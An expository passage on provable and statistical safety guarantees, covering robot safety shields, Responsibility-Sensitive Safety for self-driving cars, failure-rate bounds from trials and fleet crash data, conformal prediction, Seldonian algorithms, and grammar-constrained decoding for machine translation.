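A fixed speed limit doesn't guarantee safety, because even a light robot with a sharp tool can injure someone at 0.25 m/s. On a real arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7%. In tests with force sensors in place of people, no impact exceeded its limit. SARA shield's guarantee assumes that sensors measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay. It also covers only the initial impact, so a separate mechanism must release anyone the arm traps.

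Barrier filters can also enforce energy limits. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a small arm's energy below 0.30 J, or about 0.8 m/s at the arm's effective mass of 0.93 kg. Its designers chose the limit by experiment, and a proof that the filter keeps to the limit can't show that the limit is right. By the thresholds that Thumm and colleagues use, 0.30 J is acceptable for blunt contact with a hand (0.49 J) but too much for contact with a face (0.11 J).

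### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No safeguard can rule out every collision on a public road, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposed a weaker goal, that an automated car should never cause an accident. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. The three researchers developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

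Each rule combines a condition, such as a minimum distance, with a proper response, which the car must make when the condition is about to fail. Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 20 m/s. The rule assumes that the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of half a second, after which it brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, the follower travels 65.4 m before it stops and the leader 25 m, so the minimum gap is 40.4 m. If the follower were sure to brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap would be 12.8 m. These numbers strongly affect how the car drives, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to settle them with regulators.

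*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove the same-direction rule. The main step shows that the follower's stopping point always stays behind the leader's. The rules don't depend on how the car chooses its actions, so they can also serve as a safeguard for a learned policy.

The proofs assume that other road users, as well as the automated car, obey certain constraints, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out. If another driver cuts in recklessly, the car may crash without breaking any rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, compares this to a comet hitting the car, which nobody would consider the car's fault.

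*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) includes a simulated run in which the vehicle follows RSS at every step and is still in a collision. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. Because some don't, RSS proves only that the vehicle won't be to blame for a collision, which may matter less to a passenger than avoiding one.

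Researchers still use RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that hand over part of their computing to remote machines. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS distances as deliberately conservative, which suits a deployed car but makes RSS less useful for finding truly critical situations. For example, a car that can no longer avoid a collision by braking may still be able to steer around the obstacle.

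### Loss of performance

The reward a robot loses to a safeguard depends partly on how often the safeguard intervenes. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this loss. If the chance of an intervention at any step is at most η and each one reduces the reward by at most Δ, the total loss is at most ηΔ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With η = 0.01, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1, out of a possible total of 100 if the robot can earn at most 1 per step.

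The calculation counts a loss only at the step where the safeguard intervenes. But one forced stop can leave a robot on the wrong side of a closing door and affect the rest of the run. Kouskoulas and colleagues also warn that a policy and its fallback may interfere with each other and block progress towards the goal. For example, a policy might keep steering a robot towards a narrow gap while the fallback keeps stopping it.

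Training can make such conflicts rarer. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a safeguard for a robot arm near a person intervened in 2.5% of steps. Replacing unsafe proposed actions before they triggered the emergency stop cut the intervention rate to about 0.25%, with no loss of performance.

### States with no safe fallback

Every proof in this section starts from a state in which the fallback works. Fulton and Platzer excluded starting states in which even full braking would not prevent a crash. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can put the car in such a state. The proof doesn't cover that state, so the engineer has to decide separately how the car should reduce the harm.

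For walking robots, even finding a fallback is difficult, because switching off the motor can let the robot fall. The lean x of the robot from the section on falls changes at a rate of x + u, where u is the motor's push. If the safeguard cuts the motor, any lean doubles about every 0.7 units of time. The two-neuron controller is a better fallback because it recovers from every lean below 1. If the safeguard checks the lean every 0.1 units of time, it can leave an unproven policy in control up to a lean of about 0.8. Even if the policy then pushes the robot toward a fall at full strength, the lean reaches only 0.99 before the next check, and the fallback can still recover.

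A humanoid would need a recovery controller with a similar proof. The learned emergency stop for the G1, described earlier, has only test results.

Cutting the power can also endanger people nearby. If a 35 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it releases about 170 J of energy. A person it hit would absorb only part of that, but Thumm and colleagues allow 1.6 J for a blunt contact with the chest.

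Current safety standards work best for machines that are safe when they stop. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) observes that much industrial practice still relies on keeping people and robots apart. A fixed arm can maintain that separation by stopping before anyone reaches it, but a humanoid that stops may fall on someone who was outside its normal reach. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. A fence still protects people from a falling robot if the fence is strong enough or far enough away.

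## What can be guaranteed from trials alone?

Nobody has proved that a fallback works for a walking humanoid, and current robot policies are too large to verify, so engineers rely mostly on trials. Trials require neither equations of motion nor access to the network's parameters. They provide a statistical guarantee, which holds only if the trials are independent of one another and come from the same conditions as later use.

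### Trials without a failure

If a robot fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance of 299 successes in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, and it is smaller for any higher p. A tester who sees 299 successes in a row can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The same calculation gives the number of trials for other rates, as long as none of the trials fails.

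| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is easy to work out mentally. The walking robot in the first section was allowed to fall in at most 1 of 1,000 five-minute walks. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 walks without a fall, or 16 days of continuous walking.

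Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 473 trials if the plan allows one failure, compared with 299 if it allows none. The tester has to choose the plan in advance. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, so if a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A team that reports only the successful test overstates its confidence.

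Trials can also lack independence without anyone noticing. A team that runs 30 trials in each of ten buildings has 300 trials but only ten samples of floors and lighting. If the robot never fails, the team can conclude only that fewer than 26% of buildings have some feature that reliably makes it fail.

### Falls in two humanoid studies

When some trials fail, testers can use an exact binomial interval. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation*, Belli, Modugno and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid and counted 21 falls in 1,024 simulated 30-second runs, a rate of 2.1%. The exact 95% interval for the true fall rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the true rate were 1.3%, 21 or more falls would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 3.1%, 21 or fewer would be equally unlikely.

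The fall rate depends on the commands the robot is given, so it is hard to interpret without them. The runs sampled a demanding range of commands, with forward speeds from −1 to 3 m/s, sideways speeds of up to 1 m/s and turns of up to 3 radians per second. In an easier test, where the robot ran straight ahead at up to 3 m/s, a policy of the same design had no falls in 1,024 runs, so the zero-failure bound puts its fall rate below 0.3%. In a third test, where the robot chased a series of targets along winding paths, 4.2% of runs ended in a fall.

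The chance of a fall also depends on the length of the run. If the risk stayed constant over time, a robot that falls in 2.1% of 30-second runs would fall in about 19% of five-minute walks. Belli and colleagues also ran the policy on a real G1, which kept its balance but visibly oscillated. They don't report how many trials or falls the real robot had, so the interval applies only to the simulation.

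In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy on the humanoid robot Tiangong 3.0. It walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes under random commands without falling. If a robot falls λ times an hour on average, the chance that it doesn't fall in T hours is e^(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 18 falls an hour, or one every 200 seconds.

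The outdoor tests included stone and brick pavements, grass and grassy slopes, at commanded speeds of up to 2.5 m/s. Fu and colleagues don't say how the ten minutes were split between surfaces or speeds, so the results don't support a separate bound for, say, running downhill.

They also kicked the robot 47 times while it stood. It stayed up five times, and 34 times it fell and got up again. The other eight kicks triggered the hardware's protection system, which ended the trial. For the 34 falls that the policy had a chance to recover from, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of failed recoveries below 8.4%. But the eight excluded kicks may have been the hardest, and if they count as failures, the failure rate over all the kicks is 17%. Nobody measured the force of the kicks, so another team couldn't repeat the test with comparable kicks.

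### How many miles a car would need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

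Even a very good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far fleets must drive when failures occur. To measure a failure rate to within 20%, a tester must see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, whatever the rate is. At the fatality rate of human drivers, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred.

| What the fleet should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
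|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the last row, a fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of showing that it is better. With 5 billion miles, it would have only a 50% chance. A fleet that is only 5% better would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

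Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They called their estimates optimistic because they had assumed that the failure rate of human drivers was known and constant. But the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes are missing from official statistics.

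### Collision figures for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about as far as the first of those calculations required. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
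|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Even at 8.8, the reduction would be about 85%, so chance can't explain the difference.

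Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over this distance. One or two deaths would not be statistical evidence that a fleet does better than the national rate, and the zero-failure bound would apply only to a fleet with no deaths.

The most recent peer-reviewed results cover 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving, up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types, but some types are too rare for this to show that it did no worse.

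Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data for others to check. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. For example, many drivers never report minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so human drivers probably look slightly better than they are.

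The results also apply to one particular service, which drives on surface streets in cities without much snow, and the human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo has changed its software many times, so the totals describe a series of systems rather than the version on the road today. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than the average driver. They don't avoid collisions altogether, since they were in about 180 crashes with injuries, regardless of who was at fault.

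### Guarantees for new environments

A robot's success rate in its training environments is a poor predictor of its success in new ones, because training has adapted the policy to those environments. The usual remedy is to set aside fresh environments for testing. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") lets researchers use the training environments as evidence too.

Before training, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training then changes it into another distribution, P, from which the robot draws a policy at random for each run. A standard form of the bound is

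failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of training environments, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from P₀. If KL is small, the policy can't have memorized much about the particular environments.

With N = 1,000, δ = 1%, KL = 10 and a 5% failure rate in training, the bound is 14.7%. It rises to 28.3% if training moves the policies further, so that KL is 100. With 10,000 environments and a KL of 10, the bound is 8.2%.

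PAC-Bayes guarantees, with 99% confidence over the choice of training environments, that the robot's average failure rate in new environments from the same source is no higher than the bound. The robot may still fail every time in a particular environment. A separate test gives a tighter bound, since 50 failures in 1,000 fresh environments would put it just under 7%. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when the engineer has too few environments to set many aside for testing.

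Majumdar, Farid and Sonar developed this approach for robots in *PAC-Bayes Control* and trained policies to minimize the bound itself. They tested it on obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and flew a small drone, the Parrot Swing, through different arrangements of obstacles. A bound computed from simulated environments holds for real flights only if the simulator reproduces the drone's motion and the obstacles it will meet.

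### Conformal prediction

Many robots have to predict what people around them will do. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, surrounds each prediction with a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. It works with any predictor, but a poor one gets a large region.

A robot might predict where a pedestrian will be one second later. An engineer records 99 predictions and measures how far each was from the pedestrian's true position. For a target error rate of 10%, the engineer sorts the 99 distances and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.6 m. From then on, the robot treats a circle of radius 0.6 m around each prediction as the region where the pedestrian may be.

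The engineer chooses the 90th distance because of how the next pedestrian's distance can rank among the 99 recorded ones. If all 100 come from the same conditions, the new distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies outside the circle only if it ranks among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%. In general, with n recorded cases and an error rate α, the engineer takes the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

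Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) state in *Conformal Risk Control* that this probability is an average over both the recorded cases and the new one. For any particular set of 99 recorded cases, the true error rate may be above or below 10%, typically by about three percentage points.

The guarantee is also an average over pedestrians. Suppose nine in ten are adults, who end up inside the circle 98% of the time, and one in ten is a child, who ends up inside it only 18% of the time. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but the robot is wrong about where children will go 82% of the time. An engineer who knows about the difference can record separate cases for each group.

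The guarantee needs fewer trials than the zero-failure bound because it holds on average. After 999 recorded cases, the chance that the next case has a larger error than any so far is at most 1 in 1,000. To state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

A robot also makes many predictions in a row. At ten predictions per second and an error rate of 10%, it would be wrong about once a second. To cover a whole walk, the engineer can record the largest error in each of 99 complete walks and take the 90th smallest. The region gets bigger, but it then contains the pedestrian for the whole of at least 90% of walks, on average. This still assumes that pedestrians behave as they did during recording, and they may walk differently if the robot now keeps further away from them.

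### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction counts each case as right or wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to mistakes that vary in size, such as the share of an obstacle that a camera system fails to mark. The system has a setting λ, where a higher value makes it mark more of the image. The engineer chooses the lowest setting for which

(total loss on the n recorded cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

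B is the largest possible loss in a single case. Adding B means assuming that the next case will be as bad as possible. With 99 cases, B = 1 and α = 10%, the total loss on the recorded cases may be at most 9, an average of 9.1%. The expected loss on the next case is then guaranteed to be at most 10%.

One test of the method used medical images in which a network had to mark growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, each with 1,000 for choosing the setting and 781 for testing, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The share therefore probably exceeded 10% in many of the divisions, as one would expect from a guarantee about the average.

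The method requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the loss may exceed the limit by nearly any amount up to B. Braking can violate the condition, since a car that brakes harder is less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but more likely to be hit from behind. An engineer can restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that or any more cautious setting, though the result may be too cautious to use.

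### Seldonian algorithms

The methods so far measure a policy or adjust its outputs, whereas a Seldonian algorithm trains the system and tests it against the user's own definition of unwanted behaviour. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced the idea in *Science* in 2019 and named it after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. UMass' *AI Safety*, the researchers' own account, requires that the user can define the unwanted behaviour, that the user can limit the probability of the algorithm producing it, and that the algorithm can answer "No Solution Found".

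A typical version splits its data in two, then trains a candidate policy on one part and tests it once on the other. Suppose the user wants a fall rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence, and the test consists of 1,000 trials. The algorithm releases the policy if it falls four times or fewer. With five falls, the upper bound on the fall rate is about 1.05%, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

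The algorithm is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of releasing a system that breaks the user's definition, but it may not find a solution. If it kept trying new candidates on the same test data until one passed, the guarantee would fail for the same reason as with the team that tested 20 policies.

In one experiment, the researchers predicted university grades for 43,303 students from entrance exams. With standard methods, the average errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 grade points, to the disadvantage of women. The Seldonian versions had to keep the difference within 0.05 points with 95% confidence, and did so without returning "No Solution Found".

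In a second experiment, the algorithm adjusted the settings of insulin pumps. The user had to mark past records in which blood sugar fell too low, but didn't need to know why it fell. The algorithm then guaranteed, with high probability, that its changes wouldn't make such episodes more frequent, though it didn't guarantee that they would become less frequent.

### Combining simulated and real trials

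Simulated trials are faster and cheaper than real ones, but their results may not hold for the real robot. Recent methods combine many simulated trials with a few paired ones, in which the real robot and the simulated one start from the same situation. The engineer uses the pairs to estimate how far the simulator is off, then corrects the simulated failure rate by that amount.

Suppose a policy fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, the real robot fails seven times and the simulated one five times, so the correction is 2 percentage points and the estimated real failure rate is 6%. If both fail together in four of those trials, their results differ in four of the 100 pairs. The approximate 95% margin of error is then 3.9 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 real trials alone. Matching the smaller margin without the simulator would take about 60 more real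 trials.

Badithela, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They tested it on policies for robot arms and report needing 20–25% fewer real trials for similar bounds. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts individual successes and failures. If its results are unrelated to the real robot's, no number of simulated trials helps.

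Simulated trials are also a limited substitute for real ones when failures are rare. If the real and simulated robots agree in all 100 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 3% of cases, according to the zero-failure bound. Without further assumptions about the simulator, the engineer still needs about 3,000 real trials to show that the real robot fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

### When the trials don't resemble use

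Every method in this section assumes that the trials and later use come from the same conditions. A robot might fail in 0.1% of its trials, none of which took place on ice. If 2% of its later use is on ice and it always falls there, its failure rate in use is about 2.1%, more than 20 times the tested rate. More trials on dry ground wouldn't have revealed this. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.1%, a tester has to know how often each condition will occur in later use to within about 0.1%.

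An engineer who knows how the conditions differ can correct for the difference. Suppose wet floors make up 10% of the trials but 30% of later use, and the robot falls in 5% of trials on wet floors and 0.5% on dry ones. It falls in 0.95% of all trials, and reweighting the trials for the new mix of floors gives a rate of 1.85%. Conformal risk control can use the same kind of weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its guarantee still holds if the weights are correct. But reweighting can't account for falls on ice, because none of the trials were on ice.

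When the conditions of use differ from those of the trials in an unknown way, the best general result limits how much the failure rate can rise. The limit depends on the total variation distance between the two sets of conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If this distance is at most 5%, a failure rate of at most 10% in the trials means a rate of at most 15% in use. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers recorded cases from differing conditions. To apply any of these bounds, the engineer must know the distance or an upper limit on it, and estimating it requires data from the conditions of use.

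Crash rates can vary widely with driving conditions. In Waymo's data, injury crashes among human drivers range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive, down to areas within each city. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

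A fleet in service provides data from real conditions, but by then the public is already exposed to the risk. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain until self-driving cars were in wide use. They recommended regulations that change as the evidence comes in, and pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability.

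## Can a translation system be built so that it never produces an ungrammatical sentence?

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) publicly compares translation systems every year. For the 2025 round, professional annotators marked the errors made by about 20 systems in each language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the average number of errors per segment. A segment is usually a paragraph and averages about 110 English words.

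| From English into | Minor errors per segment | Major errors per segment | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Serbian | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| Estonian | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.69 |

The last column shows how closely the annotators' scores for the same translations were correlated, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

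The counts include errors of every kind, and probably only a small share are grammatical. In *LQM* (2026), a study of six language models translating between English and seven Arabic dialects, grammar accounted for 5.3% of the marked errors and mistranslation for 60%. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a collection of annotated translations involving Chinese languages, reports grammar shares of 7.1% in one set and 5.1% in another. If the share at WMT were also 5%, the average system would make about one grammatical error per 2,000 words of Ukrainian or 450 words of Icelandic. This is only a rough guess, because Icelandic has many more word endings to get wrong than Chinese does.

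The averages also mix strong systems with weak ones. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents found that 5.8% of the words in Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations were part of an error of some kind, compared with 7.8% in the professional human translation. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had 9.6%, including many errors in grammatical agreement, such as an adjective whose ending doesn't match its noun. In a separate test with 465 hand-written items, misused verb forms were still common in translations from English into Russian. Newer models have since replaced many of these systems.

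### No complete grammar to prove against

To prove that a translator never produces an ungrammatical sentence, an engineer needs an exact definition of a grammatical one. A formal grammar provides this through a finite set of rules that determines whether any given string of words belongs to the language. The designers of a programming language define its rules, but any grammar of English or Serbian is an attempt to describe what speakers already do, and speakers don't fully agree.

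Even trained annotators have trouble marking errors consistently. In the official Serbian evaluation, they left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. Their instructions often don't help much. For example, the guidelines reproduced in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) define a grammar error as "Problems with grammar, other than orthography". *M-GATE* (2026), a set of grammar tests in several languages, avoids the difficulty because it includes only errors that no expert would dispute and excludes any rule that has changed in the last 12 to 18 months.

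Simple grammar rules also produce sentences that speakers reject. English allows "the rat that the cat bit died", which puts one clause inside another. Applying the same rule again produces "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Most readers find this second sentence unacceptable, but a grammar that excludes it needs an arbitrary limit on how deeply clauses can be nested. Acceptability also comes in degrees, whereas a formal grammar only classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

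The English Resource Grammar shows how much of English a careful, handwritten grammar can cover. Linguists have been writing it since the 1990s, aiming to accept only real English. *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus* (Baldwin, Bender and colleagues, 2004) tested it on a random sample of written English. The grammar's dictionary contained every word in only 32% of the sentences. The grammar found at least one structure for 57% of those, and 83% of the sentences it parsed had a correct structure among the results. It therefore analysed about 47% of the sentences correctly even when it knew every word. Later versions guess how unknown words behave and parse most ordinary text.

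The grammar accepted the other 17% of the parsed sentences only by giving them the wrong structure. This is a sign of over-acceptance, because its rules allow combinations that they probably shouldn't. The figure doesn't directly measure how many ungrammatical sentences the grammar would accept. Such a measure would depend heavily on the test sentences, because a single wrong ending is much harder to catch than a random string of words. A rule that helps a grammar cover more real sentences may also let in more ungrammatical ones.

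If the grammar accepts an ungrammatical sentence, the translator may produce it despite the proof. Rejecting a good sentence only means that the translator has to say the same thing another way, or say nothing. An engineer who cares most about the guarantee can therefore use a small, strict grammar that covers only part of the language.

### Grammatical Framework

Grammatical Framework, a programming language for writing grammars, takes this approach. Aarne Ranta began developing it in the late 1990s. It separates a sentence's meaning from how each language expresses it. The languages share an abstract syntax, which describes trees that represent meanings. Each language also has its own concrete syntax, which turns these trees into words.

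Take the translation of "these pizzas are delicious" into Italian:

1. The English grammar parses the sentence into the tree Is(These(Pizza), Delicious). The tree contains no word order and no endings.
2. The Italian grammar looks up Pizza and finds a feminine noun with the forms "pizza" and "pizze".
3. The rule for These chooses the plural noun and the matching feminine word, which gives "queste pizze". It also passes on the labels "feminine" and "plural".
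4. The rule for Is uses those labels to choose the verb "sono" and the adjective "deliziose". The result is "queste pizze sono deliziose".

If the tree contains Wine instead, the masculine label gives "questi vini sono deliziosi". The grammar's author writes the agreement rule once, and it applies to every noun.

The proof that the output is grammatical works up the tree from the dictionary entries, which are well formed to begin with. Each rule builds a well-formed phrase as long as its parts are well formed, so the whole sentence must be well formed too, however large the tree. But if the author has entered a wrong plural, the translator will get that plural wrong every time.

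The system can't translate every sentence, because it has no tree for those the source grammar can't parse. Other sentences have several trees, and the system has to choose one. "I saw her duck", for example, may describe a bird or a movement. A neural network could make that choice, or even build the tree directly from the source text. The output would still be grammatical, since the guarantee depends only on the step from tree to words. This resembles the safeguards for robots, where a small checked component guards against the mistakes of a large unchecked one.

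Ranta's group also built a translator for unrestricted text that marks its output in three colours. Green means a grammar for a specific subject produced the translation, so it should also preserve the meaning. Yellow means the system used only general syntax rules. Red means the system could not parse the whole sentence and translated it in pieces, which may not fit together. A user who wants every sentence translated therefore has to accept some output without the guarantee.

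### Constrained decoding

Most translation systems today are large language models, which have no separate step that turns a tree into words. They write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000, and the system draws one. Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged but prevents the system from drawing certain tokens.

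Suppose a tiny grammar allows "the", then any number of repetitions of "old", then either "dog sleeps" or "dogs sleep". The system has written "the old dogs". It chooses the next token as follows:

1. A parser reads the text so far and keeps track of every way in which it could begin a grammatical sentence.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, the parser checks whether the text plus that token could still begin a grammatical sentence. "Sleep" passes. "Sleeps" and "old" fail.
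3. The system sets the probability of every failing token to zero. This is known as masking. If the model had given "sleep" 50% and "sleeps" 30%, only the 50% is left.
4. The system scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%, then draws a token.

The system allows the token that ends the output only when the text is already a complete sentence.

The proof uses another invariant, which is that the text so far can always be extended to a grammatical sentence. This is true of the empty text, and it stays true because the parser rejects any token that would make it false. When the output ends, it is a complete sentence of the grammar. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for a network of any size, even one with random parameters.

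In practice, the parser has to work with pieces of words. If the vocabulary splits "sleeps" into "sleep" and "s", the parser must still forbid "s" after "the old dogs sleep". Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so tools do much of the checking in advance.

The choice of grammar also matters. A parser can always determine whether an unfinished text can still become a valid sentence if the grammar is context-free, the type that defines the basic syntax of most programming languages. No method can do this in every case for the more powerful formalism behind the English Resource Grammar, so an engineer would have to simplify that grammar first and lose some of its precision.

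A translator for ordinary text also has to write surnames, product names, and new or foreign words that no dictionary contains. If the grammar lets any unknown string act as a name, the model can write a misspelt verb where a name could stand, and the parser will accept it. If the grammar allows only names from a list, the translator can't write any other name.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

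Masking can also change which grammatical sentences the system prefers. Suppose the model must choose between tokens A and B. It gives A a probability of 0.9, but only a tenth of what it would write after A is valid, while everything it would write after B is valid.

| First token | Model's probability | Valid share of continuations | How often masking chooses it | Share of the model's valid outputs |
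|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 47% |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 53% |

Both tokens can begin a valid sentence, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and the system picks A 90% of the time. Without masking, the model produces a valid sentence with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Sentences that start with A contribute 0.09 of this, so they make up only 47% of the model's valid outputs.

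A translation model might begin a phrase that the grammar doesn't let it finish as it otherwise would. The mask then forces the model to continue differently, and because it can no longer change how the sentence began, the result may be clumsy or change the meaning.

One exact remedy is to let the model write freely, discard invalid outputs and try again until one is valid. In this example 19% of attempts succeed, so the system needs about five on average. For long texts and strict grammars, nearly every attempt may fail. An engineer could also leave the model unconstrained and only compute bounds on how often its output breaks a checkable rule, as *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does.

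Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster remedy in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Ideally, the system would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model's continuation will be valid. Here the weights would be 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, which are in the right ratio. Calculating this chance exactly would require examining every possible continuation, so their algorithm estimates it. It starts by assuming that the chance is 100% everywhere, which makes it identical to ordinary masking at first. Each time it generates an output, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimates accordingly.

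If the invalid tokens come directly after A, the algorithm learns after one visit that 90% of A's continuations are invalid, and from then on it picks A 47% of the time. If they come much later, it may need many samples to learn this. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, and in their experiments the outputs moved closer to the model's own distribution over valid text. Convergence may still be too slow for a translator that has to produce one good sentence immediately. Both methods guarantee grammatical output.

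### Dead ends and length limits

The invariant ensures that the text can still be finished, but not that the system will finish it, so constrained decoding guarantees safety but not liveness. In the tiny grammar, for example, a model could write "the old old old" forever without breaking a rule.

Real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens. If they stop in the middle of a sentence, the user gets an ungrammatical fragment. To avoid this, the parser can also calculate the shortest way to finish the sentence and forbid any token that would leave too few tokens to do so.

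Suppose the limit is eight tokens, including the one that ends the output, and the system has written "the dog that the". If the next word is "cat", the shortest ending is "chased sleeps" and the end token, for a total of eight. If the next word is "old", the system still needs a noun and would reach nine, so the parser forbids "old". With this extra rule, every output is a complete sentence, provided the limit leaves room for at least one. But a translator close to the limit may have to leave out part of the source text.

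A parser that checks the rules only approximately can also lead the system into a dead end, where no token is allowed. For example, if it compares only neighbouring words, it may let the model write "neither the dog sleeps" and detect only at the end that "nor" is missing. The system then has to go back and change an earlier word, or give up. An exact check of whether the text can still be finished prevents this.

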